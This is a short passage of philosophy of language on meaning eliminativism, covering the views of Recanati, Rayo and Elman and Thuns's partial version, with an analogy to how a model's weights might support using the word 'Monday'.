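On these theories, the speaker still contributes a lot. Recanati's eliminativist needs a large store of past uses, Rayo's speaker needs a well-filled grab-bag, and Elman's network needs connections that embody much of what it has learned about events. The theories deny only that this knowledge is divided into one meaning for each word. Similarly, a model's weights could supply almost everything it needs to use "Monday" without containing a separate item for the word. Thuns, in *Partial meaning eliminativism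 and literalness*, thinks that even denying that words have their own meanings has little appeal as a claim about all words, and defends a partial version.
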